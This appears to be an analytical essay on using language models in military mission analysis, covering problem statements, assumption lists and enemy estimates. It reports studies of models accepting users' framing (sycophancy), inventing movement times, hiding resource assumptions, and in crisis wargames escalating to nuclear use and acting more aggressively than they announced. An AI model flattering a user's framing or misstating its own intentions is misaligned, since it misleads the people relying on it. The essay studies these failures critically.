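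Spurlin wants the problem statement to include such tensions, among them time limits and the competing aims of other groups. One of the formats he offers is a question followed by bullet points, so staffs can turn the tensions into a list without AI. The claim that models do this more often is inferred from their usual style, and no one appears to have counted how often it happens in military drafts.

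A model may also take its account of the problem from the person asking. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models with people on about 3,000 requests for personal advice. The models accepted the asker's framing in 90 percent of their answers, and people in 60 percent. One person, after several falls and a near miss with a car while longboarding, asked how to become more fearless. GPT-4o offered strategies for being less afraid, while a human replied that the fear was a valuable friend. The human rate shows that accepting the question as asked is normal and often right. The size of the gap may differ for planning prompts and for models newer than those tested, which date from 2024 and 2025.

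*Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) argues that models go along with the user's framing because that is the simplest way to meet their training objective, and that "complacency" describes this better than "flattery" does. An officer who asks for "a problem statement for our attack on Bridge A" has already described a river crossing as an attack. If the reply also calls it an attack, he may think the order supports his reading, when the word came from his own prompt.

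### Fourteen students against two

The most direct trial of AI models in mission analysis took place at the US Army Command and General Staff College. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026), a Small Wars Journal article by an instructor and a student at the college, compares two teams that prepared a mission analysis brief from the same scenario. A staff of 14 students worked in the usual way from the order, its annexes and the commander's guidance, with minimal AI support. The other team, two students, built a set of AI agents (models with set roles, instructions and documents) on the Army's Vantage platform.

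One agent handled the general analysis, including tasks, constraints, facts, assumptions and risks. Another handled IPOE, and a third combined their output into a timeline, a problem statement, a mission statement and criteria for comparing courses of action. The students later added a fourth agent to assemble the brief. The agents ran on models equivalent to GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025. Weist and Kepley had a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write the agents' instructions to avoid bias.

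Weist and Kepley report that the human staff took about five hours, 4.5 on analysis and half an hour on slides, plus another half an hour for rehearsal. The AI team took two hours, one to set up the agents and one to generate the products. The gap in person-hours was much wider, roughly 70 to four. However, the two teams did not produce the same things, because the agents could describe maps and overlays but not draw them.

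Weist and Kepley report that the AI brief scored 60 percent overall, on a scale where 100 percent meant an exact match with the human brief, and 90 percent without the slides that relied heavily on visuals. The IPOE section scored 30 percent with its missing graphics taken into account. Weist and Kepley judged the model's problem and mission statements clearer, more concise and closer to doctrine than the students', which were occasionally verbose.

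The time saving is large enough that officers who could produce a usable text in two hours have good reason to take it seriously. The ratings are harder to interpret, because they come from one trial with one scenario and the article does not explain who assigned the percentages or how. The scale also fits poorly with the finding about clarity, since a model statement that improves on the students' version cannot be an exact match. If both teams had mistaken the task for the purpose, the AI brief would have scored higher for repeating the error. To find out which team understood the problem better, someone would have had to compare both briefs with an independent reading of the order.

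A statement's clarity also does not reliably show how good its content is. A verbose statement may be badly written, or it may contain a complication that the shorter one left out. Weist and Kepley do not print either team's statements, so readers cannot tell which happened. They also did not measure anchoring, which would have required giving the two briefs to separate groups of planners and comparing the courses of action each group developed.

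They do address automation bias. They grant that staffs may accept polished text uncritically, that junior officers may lose skills, and that a coherent document can hide trade-offs that a human staff would have exposed by arguing. They reply that people must validate the output, that units should train staffs in "AI tasking", and that commanders and staffs still make the decisions. They argue that if a staff treats a model's draft with the scepticism it would apply to any recommendation, the useful friction remains and officers have more time to frame the problem creatively.

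This reply is strongest on time, since the three hours saved would allow several officers to write their own problem statements and argue about them. But the experiment didn't use the time that way, and the larger saving came from replacing 14 people with two. A unit that cuts its staff that far loses most of the people who would have argued about the problem statement.

Validation is good at catching errors that conflict with the map or the order. The captains at Fort Polk report that their section chiefs caught wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines, invented names for control measures, and movement times that were wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. A missing purpose is harder to catch because it leaves no false statement to check, and the captains could report only the errors that somebody noticed. Experience does not fully protect against wrong suggestions either. Even the most experienced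 radiologists did much worse on images that came with one.

The comparison with an ordinary staff recommendation also has limits. If a commander asks a planner why he left out Bridge B, the answer may reveal how he read the order. A model will answer the same question, but its explanation is newly generated text and may not reflect how it produced the draft. Weist and Kepley also say that the AI's impartiality revealed hidden assumptions, but they give no example. The safeguards they recommend are sensible, but the experiment did not test whether they work.

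### How much the prompt matters

The experiment shows that instructions affect what a brief contains. The AI team's brief lacked some elements, including risk assessments, and Weist and Kepley traced the omissions to gaps in the instructions. It is less clear whether better instructions produce a better account of the problem.

In a master's thesis, *Prompt Engineering and Management Decision Making*, Sirch (2026) tested three kinds of prompt on three business cases. The first gave the model the case and a minimal task. The second added a role, a format and a core question, and the third also told the model to break the case into components and put them in order. Forty-one practitioners each rated the results for one case on a five-point scale. In the most clearly defined case, about a plastics manufacturer, the second prompt scored 0.35 points higher than the first, and the third scored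 0.81 points higher than the first. The other two cases showed no statistically clear departure from this pattern.

These ratings concern how well the model organised a problem it had been given. The plastics case listed its core problem and objective under separate headings, so the model did not have to find them. Sirch also used only one model and generated one output for each combination of prompt and case, so the raters compared nine texts in all. The ratings give a staff reason to expect a tidier draft from a detailed prompt, but tidiness may make a narrowly defined problem more convincing.

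In a larger experiment, reported in *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing*, Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people with design experience to find new ways of seeing a stated problem, such as a growing office that can no longer agree on where to have lunch. Some worked alone. Others received frames generated by GPT-4o, talked with it freely, or used it within a nine-step method. Fifteen expert designers then rated the frames for novelty and usefulness without knowing how each was produced.

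They found no statistically significant difference between working alone and any of the three ways of using the model. The study was only large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so a small benefit remains possible. Among participants who used the model, those who understood reframing better produced more novel frames. This difference did not appear among people working alone. One participant complained that the model could not understand why the shared lunch mattered to the office. A planner might have the same complaint about a draft that treats the bridge as an end in itself.

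The way a user frames an opinion also affects how much it influences a model. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested 14 models on 42,000 questions and found that users' opinions influenced all of them. The effect was strongest when the user presented the opinion as shared with the model, as in "we think", and weakest when the user attributed it to another AI. Staff officers often write "we think". If the finding carries over to their work, a prompt such as "We think the main problem is the battalion at Bridge A. Draft the problem statement" is a poor way to find out whether the battalion is the main problem.

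Instructing the model to challenge the user may not be enough. When Cheng and colleagues told GPT-4o not to accept the asker's framing, it accepted the framing less often, but many of its challenges were superficial. Ofsa and Topcu's prompt stated that a stakeholder could be an environmental factor, but none of the 25 answers included the mission's operating environment. Both results come from older models, and current ones may follow such instructions better. The templates that Chapa and Cantu recommend would at least keep one officer's first impression out of the prompt. But if a template never asks for the purpose, every team that uses it will leave the purpose out.

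### Checking the two statements

The simplest check is to trace each clause back to the order. In the draft "The brigade must defeat an enemy battalion and seize Bridge A before 06:00," the bridge and the time come from the division. "Defeat an enemy battalion" is not among the brigade's tasks, so the model or the officer added it, and the staff should decide whether to keep it. "Seize" has replaced the division's "secure", which may matter if the division also expects the brigade to protect the bridge.

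The staff then has to check in the other direction, from the order to the draft. Someone marks the purpose, the constraints and the main unknowns in the order and looks for each in the two statements. This finds omissions, which the first check cannot. In this example, it shows that the draft omits the division's crossing. Whoever does this check has to read the order itself, because a model's summary may have omitted the same passage.

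Spurlin reports a doctrinal technique of restating the problem in several ways to see whether different obstacles appear. He also suggests that people write down their ideas silently before sharing them. One or two officers could therefore write a rival statement before they see the model's. It is a real rival if the staff can find a plan that satisfies one statement but not the other. "Capture the Bridge A crossing before dawn" is a paraphrase because any plan that satisfies it also satisfies the model's statement, and vice versa. "Open a route across the river for the division" is a real rival because a plan to cross at Bridge B would satisfy it but not the model's statement. A model could supply extra versions, but given Shin and colleagues' results, it should not be the only source of them.

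If the draft lists several demands, the staff can ask which to give up if the brigade cannot meet them all, and take the answer to the commander. The staff can also run the request again in a new conversation, without phrases like "we think" or "our attack". If the new problem statement no longer mentions the battalion, the emphasis on it probably came from the officer's wording. If the battalion is still there, that is weaker evidence than it seems that it belongs there, because a model can repeat the same error across runs. ChatGPT-3.5 missed the operating environment in all 25 separate runs.

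## Facts, assumptions and constraints

The brigade's problem statement rests on a longer set of claims about the bridge, the enemy and the brigade's own resources. The staff sorts these claims into facts, assumptions and constraints, which largely determines what anyone will check. Scouts and staff officers try to confirm assumptions but take facts as given when they plan. If a language model puts a claim on the wrong list, or leaves it off all three, the brigade may never investigate it.

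### The tests of an assumption

Every plan needs assumptions. Military Strategy Magazine's *Assumptions* gives the example of an invasion, where planners must make educated guesses about how the population will react and how much of the promised aid will arrive. To limit such guesses, US Army doctrine requires an assumption to be valid, meaning likely to be true, and necessary, meaning that planning cannot continue without it.

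"The reserve will need at least six hours to reach Bridge A" passes both tests if the intelligence section has grounds for the figure, because the brigade needs an arrival time to plan its defence of the bridge. "Local farmers will stay away from the bridge before dawn" is probably true, but if no part of the plan depends on it, the staff should drop it. The Marine Corps Association's *Marine Corps Planning Web*, a planning card, adds that an assumption must not assume away something the enemy can do. "The enemy will not blow up the bridge" breaks that rule, because a force that holds a bridge can usually destroy it, and a staff that assumes otherwise leaves out the hardest part of its problem.

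A fact has to meet a higher standard than an assumption. *Managing Assumptions in Planning and Execution* (Marshall, 2011) quotes the joint doctrine of the time, which defined a fact as information "known to be true" and gave verified locations of forces as an example. The Army expects staffs to clear assumptions with higher headquarters where possible and to replace them with facts as soon as they can. Rewording can make an assumption look like a fact, even though only evidence can justify the change.

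### How a drafted list goes wrong

Suppose the engineer annex to the division's order contains the line "Bridge A assessed from imagery as able to carry tanks; not confirmed on the ground." A language model asked to list the facts may shorten this to "Bridge A can carry tanks." The shorter line is easier to read, but it turns an assumption into a fact. Officers made this mistake long before they had language models, and Thayer Leadership's *Assumptions vs. Reality*, a blog post by a former Army officer, calls it an "ambush" for any leader. But an officer who shortens the line himself has at least read the qualifications he leaves out.

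A model can also misread a figure in the order or supply one that isn't there. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) describes a week-long wargame in late May 2025 at the US Army War College, a school for senior officers. Its staff tried out Donovan, a system from the company Scale AI that gives military users access to language models. When users needed movement times, Donovan guessed from its data instead of calculating them. It also could not reason reliably about distance and terrain, which made its movement tables worse. The captains at Fort Polk also got wrong movement times, with errors of up to an hour. If the reserve's arrival time is wrong by an hour, the brigade could still be crossing the bridge when it needs to be defending it.

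A third weakness Wilcox and Pfaff report is that Donovan could not retain earlier exchanges unless users managed its memory. A planner who corrects a figure in the morning might therefore find the old figure in the afternoon's draft.

Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, found related problems with a different tool. They used Palantir's commercial AIP platform to build a system that drafts courses of action for a battalion. They gave the model extra training on manuals and other military documents, then tried it on scenarios that senior military professionals had drafted. It showed promise on some, but it had trouble interpreting data, handled graphics poorly and gave inconsistent outputs. Mission analysis draws on the same maps and reports as course-of-action development, so a tool that misreads a report in one step will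 probably misread it in the other.

These findings are from 2025, and some of the weaknesses are easy to fix. A system that uses a calculator can avoid arithmetic errors, though its answer will still be wrong if it starts from the wrong road or speed. Units also do not always have the latest version of a tool. According to Wilcox and Pfaff, the programme that paid for Donovan's licences could not pay for further development, so Donovan's performance did not improve.

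A draft can also leave out important lines. The division needs the bridge standing, so its order might prohibit artillery fire within 300 metres of it. If the model's list omits this constraint, the staff may build every course of action around a bombardment it isn't allowed to fire. Somebody, perhaps the artillery officer or the division itself, will probably notice eventually, but by then the staff may have used most of its planning time.

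The staff have no such check when the order also omits something. Suppose the enemy controls a dam upstream and could flood the approaches to the bridge. If neither the order nor the draft mentions the dam, the staff will find out about it only if somebody happens to think of it.

### Why an omission is harder to notice

An officer who doubts the line "Bridge A can carry tanks" can check it against the engineer annex. If the draft has twelve lines, he has twelve checks to make and knows when he has finished. He has to read the whole order to find a missing prohibition, as he does to find a missing purpose. To find the dam that the draft left out, he needs a map and some imagination, and he cannot know when to stop looking. Selective recall may make omissions even harder to find, since a missing item brings nothing to mind.

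The lists also affect what the brigade's scouts look for. An assumption about the reserve leads to a question for the commander and then a task for a patrol, which may find out if the assumption is false. A false "fact", or something missing from the lists, doesn't prompt this check. The normal routine is therefore best at catching mistakes in claims the staff already know are uncertain.

### What one mislabelled premise costs

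Suppose the brigade's plan rests on four listed assumptions:

- the reserve needs at least six hours to reach the bridge;
- the approach road stays passable;
- the division's artillery is available;
- the neighbouring brigade holds the southern flank.

Each assumption is 90 percent likely to hold, and the failure of one does not change the odds of the rest. The plan also needs the bridge to carry tanks. This is 70 percent likely, but the draft lists it as a fact, so a reader will take it as certain.

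chance that the four listed assumptions hold = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.66

chance that all five premises hold = 0.66 × 0.7 = 0.46

A careful reader of the draft would estimate a 66 percent chance that all the plan's premises hold, but the true figure is 46 percent. Even 66 percent may surprise a staff that approved each assumption separately as very likely. Neither figure is the chance of victory, because a brigade can adapt when a premise fails and can lose even when every premise holds.

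Because the draft lists the bridge's capacity as a fact, the scouts are also likely to be sent to check something less useful. Confirming one of the four listed assumptions raises the chance that all five premises hold from 46 to 51 percent, while confirming that the bridge can carry tanks raises it to 66 percent. The bridge is the most valuable premise to check, but nobody has a reason to check it. Had the draft listed it as an assumption, it would have been just as uncertain, but someone would have had to investigate it.

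In practice, the premises would not be fully independent. Heavy rain, for instance, could both close the approach road and slow the reserve. If the five premises tended to fail on the same occasions, the chance that all of them hold could be as high as 70 percent. If no two ever failed together, it would be 30 percent. A staff can rarely estimate such odds well, so the exact figures matter less than how much sounder the plan looks on paper than it is.

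*Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War*, a Small Wars Journal primer for joint planners, recommends a short list of assumptions, as Barton does. A plan is safer when it depends on fewer things, but deleting an assumption from the list does not stop the plan from depending on it. If the plan also needs the enemy to leave the dam alone, and that is 80 percent likely, the chance that all the premises hold falls to 37 percent whether or not anyone has listed the assumption about the dam.

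### Two exercises at the Army War College

In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe two occasions in July 2025 when officers planned with Donovan. Wilcox helps run a research group at the U.S. Army War College, and Metcalf is the principal editor of its *AY27 Campaign Planning Handbook* (2026).

On 18 July, students on a course for theatre army staffs, the headquarters that run the Army's forces across a region, played a wargame set in the Pacific. One team had Donovan, which was running OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers discouraged the team from using it at the outset because of what earlier experiments had shown. As soon as the rules allowed it, still in an early phase, the team asked Donovan for solutions. The plan it produced looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the team adopted it. Thirty minutes into play, the players realised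 that they didn't have the resources for the plan. One of them still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the episode delayed necessary changes and nearly made the team lose the game.

The plan depended on the resources being there, an assumption Donovan had not stated. Stating it would have given somebody a reason to count the resources.

Wilcox and Metcalf call the episode anchoring and automation bias. They observed a team adopt a flawed plan, discover the flaw and hear one member appeal to the machine. They report no comparison with a team that worked without Donovan, so the episode does not show whether its plan held the team back for longer than a colleague's would have. Officers can also overlook their supplies when they plan without software. The evidence of automation bias is stronger, although it consists of one remark by one player.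 The player made it after the team had found the flaw, when Donovan's approval no longer indicated whether the plan could work.

The episode also complicates the advice to think before opening a model's draft. The organisers discouraged this team from using Donovan for a period, and the team turned to it as soon as that period ended. Waiting gives planners little protection against anchoring unless they use the time to write something down.

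The other exercise took place on 1 July, when Army officers on the basic course for strategists had to propose US policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. But neither they nor Donovan raised Taiwan, which the scenario did not mention. The lead facilitator noticed the omission and said student proposals had been neglecting Taiwan since it dropped out of the news.

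The students' final view on how forcefully to respond was far from the model's first answer. They might have ended even further from it had they not seen it, but the exercise is not a clear case of anchoring. If the facilitator was right that students had been leaving Taiwan out for some time, Donovan did not cause the omission, though it also did not correct it. The person who spotted the gap had watched other groups do the exercise and could compare them.

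Wilcox and Metcalf describe the evidence from both exercises as "anecdotal and experiential", which is fair. The War College planned further study, and Wilcox and Pfaff mention a wargame due in spring 2026 that was also meant to set standards for evaluating such systems.

### The dispute over abduction

Wilcox and Metcalf draw a much broader conclusion from the Taiwan exercise, that generative models cannot reason abductively. In philosophy, abduction usually means inferring the best explanation for an observation. A scout who sees enemy engineers carrying crates under the bridge, and infers that they are preparing to blow it up, is reasoning abductively. Wilcox and Metcalf use a more demanding definition, under which abduction is inference about problems that have no precedent.

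Wilcox and Metcalf argue that a generative model predicts from patterns in past data, while decisions in war do not follow a pattern. They cite the historian Lawrence Freedman, who found no meaningful pattern in his study of command since the Korean War. A system that depends on patterns would then fail in the unfamiliar situations where commanders most need help. Wilcox and Metcalf also consider the reply that machines can learn from many simulations, and answer that simulations still depend largely on the data available at the start.

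The Taiwan exercise is a poor test of this argument. Taiwan has been central to relations between China and the United States for decades, and the connection will appear many times in the public text used to train a model, so raising it required no new insight. The students, who can presumably reason abductively, also left Taiwan out. A simpler explanation for the model's omission is that nothing in the scenario or the students' papers pointed to Taiwan, and the model kept to that material. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that no amount of prompting can draw unforeseen insights from a limited model, but they do not report whether anyone asked Donovan what the papers had left out.

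If abduction has its usual meaning, some evidence counts against the claim. Diagnosis is a textbook example of abduction, because a doctor infers a disease from its symptoms. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, a version of GPT-4 working alone scored at least as well on written cases as the physicians who used it. Wilcox and Metcalf could accept this result and reply that written cases with known answers are not unprecedented problems. But the claim would then be hard to test at a staff college, where instructors build exercises around situations they already understand.

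Wilcox and Metcalf cite *Neocentaur* for the claim about abduction, but Wilcox wrote that 2025 Modern War Institute article with William Barry, so the citation adds little independent support. Barry and Wilcox recommend hybrid systems that combine generative models with symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules. Such rules could improve a movement table. A rule that every China scenario must mention Taiwan would also have worked on 1 July, but only if someone had thought of Taiwan beforehand.

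GPT-4o dates from 2024, and two exercises with it are weak evidence about what later models can do. Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge that the technology has already advanced. Their practical warning does not depend on the argument about abduction. If a scenario and a staff's papers both omit a subject, a model working from them may omit it too, and that omission does not show that the subject is irrelevant.

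### Do models expose hidden assumptions?

Advocates of AI planning claim almost the opposite, that models reveal hidden assumptions. Weist and Kepley reported this from the Command and General Staff College but gave no example. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that novices in the college's November 2025 wargame made deeper use of doctrine. This may well have improved their lists of assumptions, but improving a novice's list is different from finding an assumption that experienced planners had missed.

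*Integración de la Inteligencia Artificial en la planificación* makes a more specific proposal. It suggests that AI could generate several courses of action from different assumptions about the enemy's intentions, the force's own capabilities and its supplies. This could be useful because if the plan for a reserve that arrives in three hours is very different from the plan for one that arrives in six, the staff knows that it must find the reserve. But the method varies assumptions that somebody has already identified, so it would not have produced the dam or Taiwan unless someone had listed them.

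Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* describes experiments with AI in wargames as fragmented and poorly measured, with "too little comparative evidence" to guide doctrine or procurement. Scale AI sells these tools and makes this point to argue for wider use of AI in wargaming, from which it could profit, but the complaint fits the record from the staff colleges.

Instructors could run a fair and inexpensive test of whether a model helps staffs identify assumptions. They could write an order that depends on a dozen unstated premises, ask some staffs to list their assumptions alone and others to do so with a model, and count how many of the twelve each group finds. They would also need to count irrelevant assumptions, since a model can produce forty in a minute. Until someone runs such a test, a staff loses little by asking a model what else must be true for its plan to work, if it has made its own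 list first and does not treat the reply as complete.

### An owner, a test and an expiry date

Marine Corps University's *3-21 Assumptions*, a lesson for planners, recommends recording assumptions and tracking each one until evidence confirms or disproves it. It also advises sending them to higher headquarters where possible, so that the commander there understands the risk a subordinate is taking. In a later lesson, *5-19 Val Assumptions*, planners return to each assumption during the wargame and work out its consequences for the course of action. The *Small Wars Journal* primer adds that thinking about how an assumption could fail should suggest branch plans, alternatives that the staff prepares in advance.

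Such a record is more useful if every line has an owner, a test and an expiry date. For the brigade it might look like this:

| Premise | Owner | Test | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge A can carry tanks | Engineer officer | Get the division's original assessment; have scouts watch for heavy vehicles crossing | 22:00 |
| The reserve needs at least six hours | Intelligence officer | Locate the reserve and time its route | 03:00, when the attack starts |
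| The approach road stays passable | Logistics officer | Check the forecast and send a patrol along the road | 01:00, when the tanks move |
| The division's artillery is available | Artillery officer | Get the division's confirmation | 18:00, when the commander approves the plan |
| The neighbouring brigade holds the southern flank | Operations officer | Confirm with the neighbouring brigade | 03:00, when the attack starts |

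An assumption's expiry date is the last moment at which an answer could still change the plan. If Bridge A cannot carry tanks, the brigade may need Bridge B, and its eight-hour repair has to start by 22:00 to finish by 06:00. An accurate report at midnight that Bridge A is too weak would be nearly useless. If an assumption is still untested at its expiry date, it goes to the commander, who can change the plan or accept the risk. Marine Corps University keeps assumptions out of operation orders because they become risks once execution begins. The distinction between assumptions and risks matters to subordinate units, whose planners customarily treat a higher commander's assumptions as facts.

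The owner of an assumption should be a person who must report the test result. Wilcox and Metcalf argue that good staff officers treat the problem as their own, and that a person, not the machine, will brief the plan and answer for it. If an officer had owned the assumption about resources on 18 July, "The machine said it was okay" would not have been an acceptable test result.

This record would still omit the bridge if the staff copied only the model's assumptions into it. The staff also has to trace the facts back to the order, as it does with the problem statement, starting with those that would ruin the plan if they were false. An officer notes beside each one any qualification in the original passage, such as "not confirmed on the ground". If no report verifies the claim, the staff moves it to the list of assumptions and assigns it an owner. For constraints, the officer who knows each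 subject can read the relevant annex and list its prohibitions before seeing the model's list.

Matters that no document mentions are the hardest to cover. The facilitator on 1 July caught one because he had seen the exercise before. A staff could therefore show its lists to someone who has planned a similar crossing but has not read the draft. Wilcox and Metcalf also want planners to break models in training, to see how the tools fail before relying on them in operations. An instructor could extend this by giving a staff a draft that contains one false fact and omits one prohibition, then recording which of the two the staff finds and how long it takes.

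## The estimate of the enemy's most likely action

The brigade's assumption that the reserve needs six hours matters only if the enemy means to fight for the bridge. If the enemy plans to blow up the bridge and leave, the reserve may never come, and the brigade needs to know how long the enemy's engineers will take to destroy it. The staff's estimate of what the enemy will do comes from the last step of IPOE, and a language model can draft it too.

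### From a list of options to a ranking

An older joint manual, *JP 2-01.3*, divides this last step into smaller ones. The staff identifies the enemy's likely objectives and desired end state, then all the courses of action open to the enemy. Next, it evaluates and ranks these courses of action and develops each one. The order matters because the staff can rank only the courses of action it has identified.

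The battalion at Bridge A has at least three options. It can defend the bridge from prepared positions, give ground and let the reserve counterattack while the brigade is half across the river, or demolish the bridge and withdraw.

The staff marks one enemy option as most likely and one as most dangerous, and its choice of the most dangerous depends on what it thinks its own problem is. The counterattack looks worst if the brigade only has to seize Bridge A, because it could throw the brigade off the bridge. Demolition may be worse if the brigade has to get a division across the river. A narrow problem statement can therefore distort the enemy estimate even when the intelligence section has read the enemy correctly.

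The staff then looks for indicators, which are things scouts or sensors could observe that are more likely under one enemy action than another. The indicators go into the event template and then into the collection plan. *FM 34-130*, an older Army manual, describes using the whole analysis to direct the intelligence effort, so a mistake in the list of enemy actions also sends the scouts to the wrong place.

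A model's draft can anchor the staff's estimate even if every statement in it is true. It may omit an enemy option, or rank one so firmly first that the staff treats the others as a formality. The staff's collection plan may then look mainly for signs of the top-ranked option. Little is known about how good such drafts are. The AI team scored 30 percent for IPOE at the Command and General Staff College, but that score is almost no help in judging its written ranking because it also reflects the missing graphics.

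### What a single report can change

Bayes' rule is the correct way to revise such an estimate. The staff starts with a probability for each enemy action and multiplies it by the chance of seeing the new report if the enemy had chosen that action. It then divides each product by the sum of the products, so the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the staff thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the enemy will defend, a 30 percent chance that it will counterattack, and a 10 percent chance that it will demolish the bridge and withdraw. Scouts then report engineer vehicles at the bridge. The staff thinks there is a 10 percent chance of seeing these vehicles if the enemy plans to defend or counterattack, and an 80 percent chance if it plans to demolish the bridge.

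| Enemy action | Before the report | Chance of the report | Product | After the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.35 |
| Counterattack | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Demolish and withdraw | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.47 |

Demolition goes from the least likely enemy action to the most likely. The enemy is still slightly more likely than not to do something else, but the staff now has good reason to plan for a broken bridge.

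Now suppose the model's draft listed only defence and counterattack. In the same two-to-one ratio, they start at 0.67 and 0.33. Engineer vehicles are equally likely under both, so the scouts' report leaves these probabilities unchanged, even though it contains the most important fact of the night and the staff has applied the rule correctly. Ten more such reports would not change them either, because no evidence can raise the probability of an option that is not on the list.

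A low rank does much less damage than an omission. If the draft had given demolition a probability of only 0.01, the first report would raise it to 0.07, a second independent report to 0.39 and a third to 0.84. (Three patrols that count the same vehicles have supplied one report.)

The staff cannot know these numbers with any precision, and the first result is sensitive to them. If an enemy about to withdraw brought engineers forward only half the time, defence would stay narrowly ahead, at 0.43 against 0.36. The effect of the omission does not depend on the odds for demolition.

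The report had only a 10 percent chance of occurring under either of the two listed options, which is a clue that the list may be incomplete. Bayes' rule only compares the listed options with one another, so somebody has to notice separately that the report fits neither of them well. One unlikely report proves little, but it is a good reason to ask what else the enemy could be doing with engineer vehicles.

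### Looking for signs of the favourite

If the draft ranks defence first, its collection plan will probably send the scouts to look for trenches and minefields. A defending enemy will almost certainly dig in. But an enemy planning a counterattack may also dig in, because it needs some troops to hold the near bank, and so may one planning a demolition, because it needs some to protect its engineers. If the chance of seeing digging is 90 percent when the enemy is defending and 70 percent in each of the other two cases, a report of fresh trenches raises the probability of defence from 0.60 to 0.66 and lowers that of demolition from 0.10 to 0.09.

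Many reports of this kind can arrive overnight, and each will seem to confirm the estimate while adding very little to it. A patrol that looks for engineer vehicles is more useful whether or not it finds them, because their presence raises the probability of demolition to 0.47 and their absence lowers it to 0.02.

People make this worse by reading the evidence unevenly. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes a 1989 experiment by Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner that closely resembles the brigade's situation. Army tactical intelligence analysts, working in pairs, read a battlefield scenario and judged which of three avenues of approach the enemy would use. They then received three rounds of 15 intelligence items. In each round, three items supported one of the two most likely avenues, three supported the other, and nine were neutral.

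The evidence was balanced, so it should have left the analysts about as confident as before. But their confidence was generally high and tended to rise, whichever avenue they had chosen at the start. They usually recognised contrary evidence but gave it less weight than supporting evidence. They often treated it as neutral and sometimes as deliberate deception. Suspecting deception is not always a mistake, since enemies do deceive, but it allows an analyst to explain away almost any contrary evidence.

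These analysts chose their own first hypothesis without software, so the experiment cannot show whether a model's ranking would anchor analysts more or less strongly. It might anchor them less, because people defend their own ideas harder than a machine's, or more, because the ranking comes with a page of reasons.

### Models that predict an opponent

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have asked language models to play an adversary or predict what one would do. Nearly all concern national leaders in a crisis, whose situation is very different from that of a battalion at a bridge.

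The most direct measurements come from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. Each turn, a model forecast its opponent's next move before choosing its own. Payne scored the moves on a scale from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (strategic nuclear war).

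| Model | Average error, in points | Average bias | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | slightly too high (6) | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | too low (43) | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | too high (55) | 8% |

Payne calls the models generally accurate, but this is hard to judge because the ladder's rungs are unevenly spaced. Major conventional operations score 80 and nuclear posturing scores 175, so an error of about 95 points can mean mistaking one for the other.

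The averages also hide the errors that would worry a staff most, which came when an opponent changed its behaviour. In one game, Claude had a commanding lead with a turn or two left and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another game, Gemini's reasoning included the possibility that GPT-5.2's empty threats were masking preparations for a real strike, but Gemini forecast only another threat. GPT-5.2 then launched a strike. A staff that receives a ranked estimate should therefore read the reasons as well as the ranking, and consider sending a scout to check a possibility that the estimate mentions but dismisses.

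Mirror-imaging is the mistake of assuming that an enemy thinks as you do. Payne reports that the models occasionally did this, which he calls projection. Claude often took stronger action than it had announced. GPT-5.2, which mostly did what it announced, attributed this to poor self-control, but Claude's written reasoning suggests it was deliberate. Projection may also partly explain the models' biases, since the restrained GPT-5.2 predicted too little aggression and the erratic Gemini predicted too much. It cannot fully explain them, because Claude was aggressive and had almost no bias. All the opponents were also language models, and skill at predicting one may not carry over to a human commander.

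Even without AI, officers mirror-image, assuming that an enemy will act as they would. The Marine Corps Association's *EMLCOA 2.0* describes Marines who, when estimating an enemy's most likely course of action, expected it to keep a quarter of its force on guard, as Marine procedures prescribe. They also expected it to break off after about four casualties, a figure from their own evacuation exercises. A model trained on a great deal of American doctrine could easily do the same, although the crisis games do not test this.

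### Escalation and the wording of the prompt

Models have often been aggressive in simulated crises. In Payne's tournament, Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which five models chose from 27 options during a simulated 14-day crisis. All five were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation.

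*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a different result from a wargame at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. At first the AI players set their own aims and found ways to avoid war, even after Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when the designers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms.

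*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) attributes the aggression to the models' training text, which, as League and Dawson quote it, covers coercion and deterrence theory far more than de-escalation. League and Dawson suspect the game's objectives instead, but admit they cannot tell, because they made only a few runs and their players also moved freely rather than choosing from a menu.

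Deadlines seemed to matter too. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of Payne's open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Payne notes that the time limits came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed.

These results give a staff more reason to check what it told the model, though they do not show that a model will overstate the enemy's aggression at Bridge A. A prompt containing "the enemy's mission is to hold Bridge A" makes defence the natural answer and gives the model a reason to leave out demolition. It would be safer to ask the model first what the enemy might be trying to achieve. An enemy that only wants to delay the division for two days does not need the bridge and might prefer to destroy it.

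### An enemy that is too typical

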